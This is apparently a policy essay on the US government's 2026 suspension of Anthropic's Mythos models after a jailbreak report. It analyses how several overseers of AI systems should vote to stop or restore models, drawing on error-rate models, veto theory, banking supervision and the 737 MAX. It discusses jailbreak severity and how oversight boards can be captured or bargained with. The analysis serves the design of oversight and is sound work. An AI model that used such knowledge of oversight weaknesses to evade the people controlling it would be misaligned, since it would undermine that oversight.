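Anthropic's published commitments go further than this list. It promised to give the government early access to any model that materially advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards, and to assign staff to help test them. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks promptly and set aside computing power for government research. The executive order had made early access voluntary, but Anthropic made these commitments just after its two newest products had been unavailable for nearly three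 weeks.

Stopping the models took far fewer people than restarting them. Lutnick acted at Trump's direction, and Kessler testified that an "is informed" letter doesn't need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which an ordinary export licence would need. Before the models could return, CAISI and the NSA judged the fixes, and the heads of various agencies gradually gave their approval. Since the order had no end date, a disagreement among them would have kept the models suspended.

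### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day of the partial return, OpenAI began a restricted preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, instead of the open launch it had planned. The preview covered three models, and OpenAI had shared its partners' names with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and later wrote that the process wasn't quite "optimal". The company said it didn't want such reviews to become the long-term default, but it considered the preview the best route to a wider release.

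A source told Axios that OpenAI couldn't follow the government's talks with Anthropic and was holding its own discussions with officials every day. The administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, this time without an export-control letter.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework the executive order had called for, but didn't publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that several senators wrote to ask for details. The Congressional Research Service had already noted that the order itself doesn't define a covered frontier model. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company in the programme may know how officials assessed it, but its customers and prospective competitors do not.

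### Was this licensing?

For 18 days Anthropic could not lawfully supply the models to foreigners without a licence. Commerce restored access by removing that requirement rather than by granting a licence. OpenAI was never under such a requirement, so releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June would not have broken any licensing rule.

In practice it could hardly have done so. An official had told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers didn't follow the path in the executive order. A person familiar with the June order told Axios it was "a de-facto licensing regime", and the Center for American Progress concluded the same.

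The description is partly right. A developer with a sufficiently powerful model now has good reason to wait for permission, and the government has begun to combine tests with a veto, as Carpenter and Ezell's approval regulation requires. But a licence also has stated conditions, and in this case nobody outside the talks could find out what they were. Without a published pass mark to prepare for, Anthropic had to keep changing its safeguards until the agencies were satisfied.

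The arrangement also partly resembles parliamentary confidence, except that a minister acting for the president takes the place of the assembly. Officials complained at least as much about Anthropic's seriousness and the loss of trust as about the fault, and Lutnick can reimpose the controls if "circumstances change", without showing that the company has broken a promise. An assembly votes in public, whereas much of what outsiders know about Lutnick's letters comes from copies that reporters obtained.

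Two releases in one summer are weak evidence of a lasting system. The administration can fairly say that OpenAI agreed to a request and that the controls on Anthropic have ended. A better test would be a developer releasing a powerful model over the government's objection, but the June order makes developers less likely to try.

### Criticism and defence of the order

Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what technical tests the order was based on, whether other public models had the same ability, and whether Commerce had judged those models by the same standard. They also asked who would decide whether to restore access, and by what criteria. An administration official had told Axios that other models fell short of the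 bar Mythos had set. This explains why the government worried about Mythos, but the bar remained unpublished, so other developers could not tell how close their models were to it.

Anthropic also argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry, because no developer can prevent all such jailbreaks.

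Critics also suspected that the June order was retaliation. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models, and a federal judge had blocked parts of that decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof he had been right to expel the company. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

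Some evidence suggests that the motive wasn't revenge. Bessent had helped the White House re-engage with Anthropic, and an official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said that some colleagues had argued for giving the company a chance. The government also asked OpenAI, with which it had no comparable feud, to hold back GPT-5.6. Impatience with Anthropic seems at least as likely a motive as revenge. But because the reasons are secret, outsiders can't rule out either, and the same secrecy would protect a future president who did want revenge. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names one political party a "trusted partner" and gives it early access to a powerful model before an election, but refuses it to the other party.

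Amazon's role is also awkward because it invests in Anthropic and supplies it, but also competes with it in AI. Rasser, who works at a national security research organisation, argues that a system is already captured by industry if a company's private complaint to a cabinet secretary can take another company's product off the market. Kessler's testimony about an independent evaluation partly answers this concern, though the evaluation would be more persuasive if someone outside the government could read it.

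Anthropic had no clear way to appeal and chose to negotiate. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but applying would not contest the need for one. Section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on court review and on notice before an agency revokes a licence. A challenger therefore has to argue that the government exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that a decision was badly reasoned.

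Speed is the best argument for what the government did. Only about a day passed between Amazon's call and the shutdown, compared with the four years the FDA took to remove Makena after its trial failed. If a jailbreak really had given the public Mythos's hacking ability, even a few days' delay could have been harmful, and the government could reverse a mistaken shutdown. Officials also tried asking before they gave an order. The Center for American Progress, which is otherwise harshly critical of the affair, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

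But urgency doesn't explain why the order included Mythos 5. Its users were vetted partners who already had the model with fewer safeguards, so cutting them off did nothing to stop strangers from jailbreaking Fable 5. The order also took a defensive tool away from organisations using it, including the NSA. Commerce may have been worried about foreign partners, but it could have let selected American organisations keep their access from the start instead of restoring it two weeks later. Urgency also doesn't justify leaving the order in force for 18 days without written reasons.

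### Safeguards for the next suspension

Anthropic had called for government to have the power to block dangerous models days before it received the letter, and it repeated the call on the day of the shutdown. It objected to the process. Most critics take a similar position, so the argument is largely over which safeguards should accompany that power.

Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft criteria for rating the severity of a jailbreak. The criteria would cover how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. The technique in Amazon's report would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. The government could publish criteria like these and still keep its test questions secret.

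However, comparing jailbreaks with existing tools would loosen the standard with each careless release. If one developer releases a model that gives dangerous help, every later jailbreak that gives the same help will look minor. A regulator would therefore also need a fixed limit that doesn't depend on what is already on the market, though the companies drafting the criteria have little reason to propose one.

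Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency that has CAISI as its technical core and can choose among different remedies.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Conditions on deployment, narrower access and fuller logs |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and compulsory fixes |
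| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

By Anthropic's account, the June case belonged in the first row of the scale, and by Sacks's account, it belonged in the third or fourth. The scale wouldn't have settled that disagreement, but it would have required someone to make a finding, and a finding that the jailbreak was narrow would have ruled out a global shutdown.

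For acute threats, Rasser proposes an emergency review of up to 72 hours, then a temporary order, then a written determination within 30 days. The burden of proof would stay with the government, and the order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. Under this schedule, if the review had begun on 12 June, the agency would have had until mid-July to publish its reasons, two weeks after the controls actually ended. The time limits would therefore not have brought the models back any sooner, but they would guard against a suspension that continues because nobody is willing to end it.

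As described, the 72-hour review comes before the order, so a dangerous model could stay in service for three days while the agency checked a claim it already considered credible. It would be safer to allow an immediate stop that lapsed after 72 hours unless the review supported it. Either version requires an agency with enough staff to finish the review on time. CAISI has about 30 people and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser replies that an emergency review would only check one claim against tests the agency had already run, and that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations. He still wants a much larger budget, and cites an estimate of $84 million a year for a properly equipped centre.

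Rasser would require unclassified findings in every case, and the Center for American Progress wants disclosure whichever legal power the government uses. Disclosure in June would have let outside experts compare the government's evidence with Anthropic's. The government could give its general reasons at once and release the technical details after the developer had fixed the fault, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. Congress could see the rest in private, and Liccardo and his colleagues offered to attend a classified meeting.

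In judicial review, a judge can examine classified evidence in private and ask whether a milder order would have been enough. Requiring the judge's decision before a suspension, as Anthropic's later draft bill does, protects best against a wrongful stop but delays action in an emergency. Congress could instead let the order take effect immediately and guarantee a hearing within days. It would need to override the exemption for export controls; otherwise, officials could avoid the court by using another letter like Lutnick's. It would also have to decide whether customers may sue. Legion Legaltech told the court that losing access was threatening its survival, but it had no part in the negotiations that decided when access would return.

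**Congressional override.** The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might be able to overturn a restriction. Under *INS v. Chadha*, that would require a new law, passed by two-thirds of each chamber if the president vetoed it. That is almost useless in an 18-day suspension. Congress could instead provide in advance that any restriction ends after, say, 90 days unless a new law extends it. The president would then need a majority in both chambers to keep a model off the market for longer. But if a divided Congress failed to act, the model would return to service even if the danger was real and the developer hadn't fixed it.

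## Rules for combining several overseers

If a restriction lapsed after 90 days without a new law, the president and both chambers of Congress would have to agree to keep a model off the market for longer. A law could instead let any one of several overseers stop a system, or require a majority to agree. Even with the same overseers and evidence, the choice of rule changes how often the group blocks a safe system and how often it allows a dangerous one.

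### Error rates under each rule

Suppose n overseers each examine a system and vote on whether to stop it. Each has a probability a of voting to stop an acceptable system and a probability b of failing to vote against an unacceptable one, and they make their errors independently. If stopping the system takes k votes, a wrongful stop happens when at least k overseers wrongly vote for it. The probability is

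W = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) aⁱ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i overseers out of n. The group misses a danger when fewer than k overseers vote to stop an unacceptable system:

M = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁻¹ C(n, i) (1 − b)ⁱbⁿ⁻ⁱ.

If any one overseer can stop the system, these formulas reduce to W = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ and M = bⁿ. If all must agree to stop it, they become W = aⁿ and M = 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ.

The results below are for five overseers with an a of 5% and a b of 20%, both invented for illustration.

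| Votes needed to stop the system | Wrongful stops | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| A single overseer, for comparison | 5% | 20% |
| Any one of five | 22.6% | 0.03% |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| A majority (three of five) | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| All five | Almost none | 67% |

Going from one overseer to five can make decisions worse. If any one of the five can stop a system, the group stops more than a fifth of acceptable systems. If all five must agree to stop it, the group misses two-thirds of dangerous ones. Requiring a majority, or just two of the five, stops fewer acceptable systems and misses fewer dangerous ones than a single overseer would. Proposals rarely consider the two-of-five rule.

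The best rule depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose one system in ten is unacceptable. On these figures, stopping a system on two votes out of five is the best rule if a missed danger is between about 4 and 290 times as bad as a wrongful stop. Below that range, requiring a majority is better, at least until a missed danger is much less bad than a wrongful stop. Above it, any one overseer should be able to stop the system. Someone who thinks a missed danger could be catastrophic may well put the ratio above that range.

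### When overseers share their evidence

Real overseers would often read the same report from the developer or rerun the same tests. Suppose that in half of cases the five overseers rely on one shared report and all reach the same verdict, right or wrong, and in the other half they judge independently. The group's error rate is then the average of a single overseer's rate and the rate in the table above.

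| Votes needed to stop the system | Wrongful stops | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 13.8% | 10.0% |
| Two of five | 3.6% | 10.3% |
| A majority | 2.6% | 12.9% |
| All five | 2.5% | 43.6% |

If any one overseer can stop a system, five independent overseers miss about one danger in 3,000, but five who rely on the shared report miss one in ten. Adding overseers wouldn't reduce that rate, because they are all wrong when the report is wrong. Sharing evidence does reduce wrongful stops under this rule, since there are fewer chances for one overseer to vote to stop by mistake. Under majority rule, sharing evidence increases both missed dangers and wrongful stops.

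Almost any danger that all five overseers missed would also be missing from the report they shared. Unanimous approval is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a rule in the Talmud that freed the accused if every judge voted guilty, because a court where no judge found anything in his favor had stopped looking. An AI board needn't go that far, but it could count five approvals based on the same report as one.

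The same paper describes how NASA has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check software whose failure could kill astronauts. Overseers of AI systems could similarly commission their own tests, and could record their votes before any discussion. Errors in logs that only the developer can produce would still affect all of them.

### The unilateralist's curse

The high rate of wrongful stops under the any-one rule is an example of a more general problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action without the others' consent, and each estimates the action's value with some random error. The action happens too often because it goes ahead if even the most optimistic of them thinks it worthwhile.

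If an action's true value V* is negative and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one person wrongly goes ahead with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). The chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as for wrongful stops under the any-one rule. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the action's true value is −1, one person acting alone goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

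Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. The average of the five estimates would probably be close to the truth, and would get closer as the group grew. This is the idea behind Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes among independent judges who are each right more often than not. But under the any-one rule, the highest estimate determines the outcome, and that estimate tends to be further from the truth in a larger group.

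The most alarmed overseer decides if any one of them can stop a system, and the least alarmed decides if all must agree to stop it. Bostrom and colleagues treat the second case as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give the veto of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example.

One of their remedies is for each agent to allow for the curse. An overseer who can stop a system alone should ask what the evidence would mean if every other overseer had decided to leave the system running after looking at it. In their model, if the values of possible actions and the errors in estimating them both follow a standard normal distribution, each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four agents only if its estimate is above 1.

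The five overseers could do the same. If each demanded enough evidence to cut their wrongful stops from 5% to 1%, and their errors followed a bell curve, each would miss 44% of dangers instead of 20%. If their errors were also independent, the group under the any-one rule would wrongly stop only 4.9% of acceptable systems and miss only 1.6% of dangers. But if all five relied on one report, the group would miss 44% of dangers.

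*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that agents who know how fallible they are can correct for the unilateralist's curse, so it isn't a flaw in collective action itself. That is true in the model, but officials would have to know how many others were checking and how carefully. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this calculation and suggest simpler norms, such as a majority vote, which follows the middle estimate and so isn't affected by one extreme opinion.

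They also raise a historical objection. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the people who could have leaked them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes their admission that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. But Ellsberg gave the public information and left others to decide what to do about it. His case is a better argument for letting a lone overseer publish a dissent and force a vote than for letting it shut down a system permanently.

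### Approving every part and rejecting the whole

Majority voting can also go wrong when overseers vote on several related questions. Suppose three overseers disagree about a system that may stay in use only if its safeguards hold and the developer can detect misuse.

| Overseer | Do the safeguards hold? | Can the developer detect misuse? | Should the system stay in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
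| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A group of overseers can find by majority vote that a system meets both requirements for approval and still vote to reject it, even when each overseer's own judgments are consistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. In their first example, a court of three judges decides by majority that a valid contract existed and that the defendant's behaviour broke it, but two of the three think the defendant isn't liable. Legal scholars had already noticed the problem in courts.

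The system stays in use if the board votes on each finding and bases its decision on the results, but stops if the board votes directly on the system. With more conditions, the two methods can diverge further. List and Pettit describe three workers considering whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority agrees that the danger is serious, that the device works and that the cost is bearable, but each worker rejects a different one of these points, so all three oppose the purchase. Likewise, if overseers voted separately on a licence's three conditions, they could approve a system that every one of them wanted to stop.

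List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always give the group a complete and consistent set of answers if it must work for every combination of consistent individual views, treat all members equally, and treat all questions alike, with the answer to each depending only on the votes on it. According to Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018), this was the first of many such results.

A board therefore has to give something up. It could let one member settle any conflict, decide certain questions first and accept what follows from the answers, or require a larger majority. With k questions, answers each supported by more than (k − 1)/k of the members can't contradict each other. For the three questions here, that means more than two-thirds, which on a board of three means everyone. None of the answers in the table is unanimous, so the board would decide nothing and the default rule would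 apply.

The problem disappears if a single ordering of the members, from most to least cautious, fits their answers to every question. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle. A and B don't fit such an ordering, because each worries about something different. Overseers with different expertise are more likely to disagree in this way, and drawing on different expertise is a main reason for having several overseers.

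Whether overseers vote on each finding or on the whole system has only a modest effect on accuracy. Suppose that, on each finding, three independent overseers each miss a real fault 20% of the time and report a non-existent one 5% of the time. If they vote on each finding, they miss 10.3% of systems with one fault and wrongly stop 1.4% of sound ones. If they vote on the whole system, they miss 9.5% and wrongly stop 2.7%.

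Whether a board votes on separate findings or on the whole system affects the reasons it can give for its decision. A licensing agency has to defend its decision in court, which would be hard if it had formally found both conditions for approval met and stopped the system anyway, so it will usually vote on the findings. A board holding a confidence vote would vote only on the whole system.

### Veto players and the default rule

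Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. In his theory, change becomes less likely as the number of veto players rises, as their preferences move further apart, and as each becomes more united internally.

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, gives the example of the European Union, where for years any one government in the Council of Ministers could in practice block a law. After the Single European Act took effect in 1987, a large enough majority could pass one, and within about five years the members had adopted hundreds of laws and completed the single market.

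Adding a veto player does not always make a model harder to stop. Suppose three overseers would stop a model once its expected harm reached $10 million, $20 million and $50 million a day. If all three must agree to stop it, the model runs until the expected harm reaches $50 million a day. Adding a fourth overseer whose limit is $30 million changes nothing, because that overseer would already have agreed to stop the model by then. Tsebelis calls such a veto player absorbed. A fourth overseer with a limit of $100 million would let the model run until the expected harm was twice as high.

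A veto protects the status quo, which for an AI system depends on whether approval continues or expires by default. If approval lasts until the overseers revoke it, an overseer with a veto can block the others from stopping the system, but if approval expires, the same veto can block them from renewing it.

In the example of five overseers, if all must agree to revoke an approval, the group misses 67% of dangers. If all must agree to renew it, any one overseer can stop the system by refusing, so the group misses only 0.03% of dangers but wrongly stops 22.6% of acceptable systems. Both laws contain the words "all must agree", and the overseers have the same evidence and opinions under each.

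The default rule also affects majority voting when somebody doesn't vote. Suppose one of the five seats is vacant but a decision still takes three votes. If revoking approval requires the three votes, the remaining members miss 18.1% of dangers and wrongly stop almost no acceptable systems. If renewing approval requires them, the members miss 2.7% of dangers and wrongly stop 1.4% of acceptable systems.

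Tsebelis doesn't favour stability or change in general, since whether people want the status quo to be hard to change depends on whether they like it. He also warns that when a political system can't change its policies, judges or bureaucrats may make policy instead. The Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic fits that description fairly well, since Congress had given the department no power designed for stopping models.

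### The UN "snapback" on Iran

In 2015 the UN Security Council adopted a default rule that reversed the usual effect of its veto. Iran had just agreed to limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with the five permanent members, Germany and the EU. The Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The Council's sanctions on Iran would end once international inspectors had reported favourably.

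Under the Council's ordinary rules, reimposing the sanctions would have needed nine of the 15 votes and no veto, so Russia or China alone could have blocked it. The resolution therefore included a procedure called snapback. UN News (2025) explains that if a party to the deal notified the Council of a significant breach, the Council's president had to put a draft resolution to a vote within 30 days. The draft would continue the sanctions relief. If the Council didn't adopt it, the old sanctions would return automatically.

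A permanent member could still use its veto, but only to block continued sanctions relief. Britain, France or the United States could bring the sanctions back alone, and Russia and China could not stop them.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025. They had their own deadline because the resolution's provisions, including the snapback, were due to expire in October, ten years after the deal took effect. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports that on 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained.

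The draft fell five votes short, so it failed without a veto. The default rule still decided the outcome, because if the same nine members had instead proposed new sanctions under the ordinary rules, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed the proposal.

China and Russia then proposed a six-month extension. On 26 September the Council rejected it, with the same countries on each side as before (Stimson, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects China-Russia resolution extending Iran nuclear sanctions relief*). The 30 days ended on 27 September, and the countries that had triggered the procedure treated the sanctions as back in force.

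Their opponents disputed that the procedure was valid. Russia said the three European countries had no legal, political or procedural grounds for using it and accused them of violating both the deal and the resolution themselves. China blamed the United States, saying its withdrawal from the deal in 2018 had left Iran no choice but to comply less. Britain replied that a participant only had to notify the Council of what it believed was significant non-performance. Iran's ambassador called the action unlawful and said his country recognised no obligation to implement it, according to the United Nations' *UN / Iran Snapback*.

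The designers had removed the veto over the outcome but left room for a dispute about whether the process had properly begun. An AI law with a similar rule would need to say who can trigger it, whether an overseer that has broken its own obligations loses that right, and which court hears a challenge while the deadline approaches. It would also need a period much shorter than 30 days for urgent dangers, because a model would keep running while the overseers deliberated, just as Iran kept its sanctions relief while the Council deliberated.

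### Vetoes as bargaining tools

The error formulas assume that overseers vote for what they honestly believe, but overseers can also use a veto to bargain. The three European countries offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. After the first vote, the two sides had eight days left to agree on a delay (Reuters, *UNSC decides not to lift Iran sanctions*, 2025), but they failed. A threat to let the deadline pass works only if the other side would rather make concessions than see it pass.

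Those demands were about the nuclear programme, but an overseer of AI could ask for something unrelated to safety. If any one overseer can stop a model, a minister could threaten to do so unless the developer opened a data centre in a favoured district. If all must agree to stop it, the last to consent could demand a larger budget from the others. Outsiders would struggle to tell these tactics from honest disagreement. Bostrom and colleagues note that Security Council members may cast vetoes out of national interest or because they see the common good differently, and that they invoke the common good either way.

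The overseer who writes the proposal has an advantage too. Suppose the model shuts down unless every overseer consents to a renewal by Friday. One overseer wants staff to review 10% of flagged conversations and another wants 50%, but both dread a shutdown. Whichever overseer drafts the terms can use their own figure, and the other must accept it or be blamed for the shutdown. According to Wikisum's *Tsebelis Veto Players*, a summary of Tsebelis's later book, this advantage grows when the drafter's position is central among the others and shrinks when the status quo is hard to change.

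The rules differ in how well they withstand one of the five overseers who ignores the evidence when voting. The table assumes that the other four stay honest and keep the same error rates as before.

| Votes needed to stop the system | Missed dangers if one member never votes to stop | Wrongful stops if one member always votes to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 0.16% | 100% |
| Two of five | 2.7% | 18.5% |
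| A majority | 18.1% | 1.4% |
| All five | 100% | Almost none |

If stopping a model requires unanimity, a developer can protect its model by winning over a single overseer. If any one overseer can stop a model, a rival also needs to win over only one to have it stopped. A majority rule resists capture better than either, although one captured member still roughly triples the dangers it misses. The two-out-of-five rule, which looked best when every overseer was honest, is more vulnerable than a majority rule to a member who wants to stop everything.

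Publishing overseers' reasons would make bargaining harder to hide. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers and supervisors to record the reason for every override of a stop and the name of the person responsible. A law could also limit what overseers may ask for in return for their votes.

### One body to stop, another to extend

The rule for stopping a system can differ from the rule for keeping it stopped. Before a rocket launch, the controller at each mission control station answers "go" or "no-go", and a single "no-go" holds the launch. This any-one rule suits a launch because a delay usually does much less harm than losing the rocket. Nuclear missile crews instead use a two-key rule, under which two officers must turn their keys together to launch. Both rules make the dangerous action harder than the safe one. Rosenbacke and colleagues would apply the two-key rule to the decision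 to run a system that acts faster than people can respond.

Stopping a model already in service is more disruptive than delaying a launch, but most of the disruption depends on how long the stop lasts. The short emergency stop that Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend, which only an independent body could extend, limits the disruption one overseer can cause by mistake. It also weakens the unilateralist's curse, which does less harm when others can undo the action.

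The results depend heavily on who can order the short stop. Suppose one supervisor can order it and a separate five-member board can extend it by majority vote, all with the error rates used above. Lasting wrongful stops almost disappear, but the two bodies together miss 24.6% of dangers, compared with 20% for the supervisor alone. The board never votes on the dangers the supervisor overlooks. Requiring a second body to confirm a stop is a form of unanimity and has the same weakness.

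If any one of five supervisors can order the short stop, missed dangers fall to 5.8% and lasting wrongful stops stay at about 0.03%, but 22.6% of acceptable systems go offline briefly. If the stop lasts three days, each review of an acceptable system causes an average of about 16 hours of unnecessary downtime. Most users could probably tolerate a three-day stop, but hospitals and security teams would need a fallback.

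The board's default rule matters as much as the overseers' did. With one of the board's five seats vacant, 18% of dangerous systems stay in service or return to it if a stop lapses unless three members vote to extend it. If the stop instead continues unless three members vote to lift it, that share falls below 3%, and the share of acceptable systems that stay off rises only to about 0.3%. On these figures, the second rule is clearly better for a model that could help with a serious attack. However, a board with three vacancies could never lift a stop under that rule, so the law would have to let a court do so.

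The law would also have to deal with repeated stops. A supervisor who disagreed with the board could keep the system off indefinitely, without anyone else's consent, by ordering a new three-day stop each time the last one ended. The law could require either new evidence or a second supervisor's agreement for a second stop on the same system.

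## Oversight split among agencies, legislatures and countries

Overseers can settle a disagreement with a voting rule only if someone counts their votes. When separate agencies, legislatures and countries have power over the same product, usually nobody does, and each decides by its own standards and on its own schedule. Some of the best measurements of how overlapping supervisors behave come from American banking, which has had them since 1863.

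### Banks examined in turn

A bank chartered by an American state has two supervisors: the state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Their examiners visit the bank, review its loans and rate it on a shared scale from 1, for a bank that raises few concerns, to 5, for one in extreme trouble. The rating affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge with another bank.

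In 1994 Congress passed a law to spare healthy banks from two examinations in one year. State and federal examiners then took turns, every 12 months for most larger banks and every 18 months for smaller ones. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013 draft, published 2014) used this rotation as a natural experiment. Comparing supervisors is usually misleading because banks choose their charters, and a risky bank may pick the supervisor it expects to be lenient. Under the rotation, a fixed schedule determined which supervisor came next, so the economists could compare the ratings each supervisor gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010.

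Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, including 69% of those to 3 or worse, and state examiners made the other 38%. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. A bank's rating therefore tended to worsen after a federal examination and improve after a state one. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion.

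After federal examiners visited, banks reported more bad loans, higher capital and lower profits, but their lending grew as fast as before. Some had started adjusting their books in the six months before the visit.

These results could mean that federal examiners were too harsh or that state examiners were too soft. Agarwal and colleagues favour the second explanation. Banks were 40% more likely to become "problem banks", with a rating of 4 or 5, if their federal ratings had been worse than their state ratings by one standard deviation more than usual. This evidence is partly circular, since the harsher examiners also assign those ratings. But states with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the government's bailout money. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these associations don't prove that leniency caused the failures.

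The study found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The most important factor was local unemployment, and shortages of money and staff also mattered. Honest officials applying the same rules to the same bank reached systematically different results. State examiners were most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when banks most need close supervision.

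Taking turns also weakened supervision overall. Banks that moved from simultaneous examinations to the rotation got better ratings and reported fewer bad loans than similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed. Their costs fell too, which was the purpose of the law.

We can use the earlier model of review intervals to compare these arrangements. Suppose a strict overseer catches an existing fault 80% of the time, a lenient one catches it 40% of the time, and their errors are independent.

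| Arrangement | Average time a fault stays in use |
|---|---|
| Both overseers review together every six months, and either can act | 3.8 months |
| The strict overseer reviews alone every six months | 4.5 months |
| The overseers take turns every six months | 6.5 months |
| The strict overseer reviews alone once a year | 9 months |

The lenient overseer's reviews help if they are added to the strict overseer's, but do harm if they replace them. The figure for taking turns is also optimistic, because it assumes the lenient overseer never reverses the strict one's decisions.

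Banks could also change supervisors. In 2007, Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision after its existing regulators became more critical of its property appraisals and one of its riskier types of mortgage. The same office shared responsibility for Washington Mutual with the FDIC. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008 with about $300 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in American history. A congressional investigation blamed the collapse largely on delays caused by the two agencies' inconsistent oversight.

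### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in January 2012 to approve the 737 MAX as a new version of an existing aircraft, and the agency approved it in March 2017, according to Fortune (2019). The FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do some of its certification work. It initially reserved the right to review MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, but late in the process it handed final approval of the system back to Boeing, according to an investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general reported in Insurance Journal (2020).

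Knowledge was also divided within the FAA. Employees involved in flight tests knew that Boeing had changed MCAS, but the certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they had not known about the change, according to Courthouse News. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that it still led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS (HSToday).

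The FAA's certification engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed on 29 October 2018. Some of them then saw for the first time how the whole system worked. Boeing aimed to redesign the software by 12 April 2019, and airlines kept flying the aircraft in the meantime. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*.

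FAA engineers then suggested grounding the aircraft because the crashes looked similar, but senior officials chose to wait for more detailed data and issued a notice supporting continued flights. Airlinerwatch (2023), citing the inspector general, reports that one engineer had drafted an analysis putting the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard. The engineer never finished it, and managers didn't review it, because the detailed flight data was missing.

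China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX first, followed by the EU and then the United States, all in March 2019. They cleared the redesigned aircraft in the opposite order, with China well behind the others.

China and the EU didn't need the FAA's consent to close their airspace to the aircraft, so they protected passengers there while the FAA hesitated. But they hadn't prevented the original mistake, because they had let the aircraft into service after the FAA certified it and had relied heavily on American work in approving it. After the second crash, by contrast, they could act on evidence that everyone had seen.

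The later disagreement is harder to judge. China may have kept the aircraft grounded longer out of caution, but it was also in a trade dispute with the United States. Airlines in different countries faced different rules for the same aircraft, though China's longer ban did not stop American airlines from flying it.

### Rival powers in Washington

Frontier AI has no comparable record because most of the oversight powers are new or still proposed. But several American bodies already have a role, and Congress could soon let two departments stop the same model.

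| Body | Role in late 2026 | Power to stop a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Controls exports and tests models | Can cut off foreign users; the FRONTIER Act might add a power over domestic use |
| Homeland Security Department | Protects civilian networks | None, unless the AI Kill Switch Act passes |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates policy and makes recommendations | None announced |
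| Justice Department's task force | Coordinates investigations and lawsuits | Only through the courts |
| State governments | Require disclosure, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits | Mostly fines |

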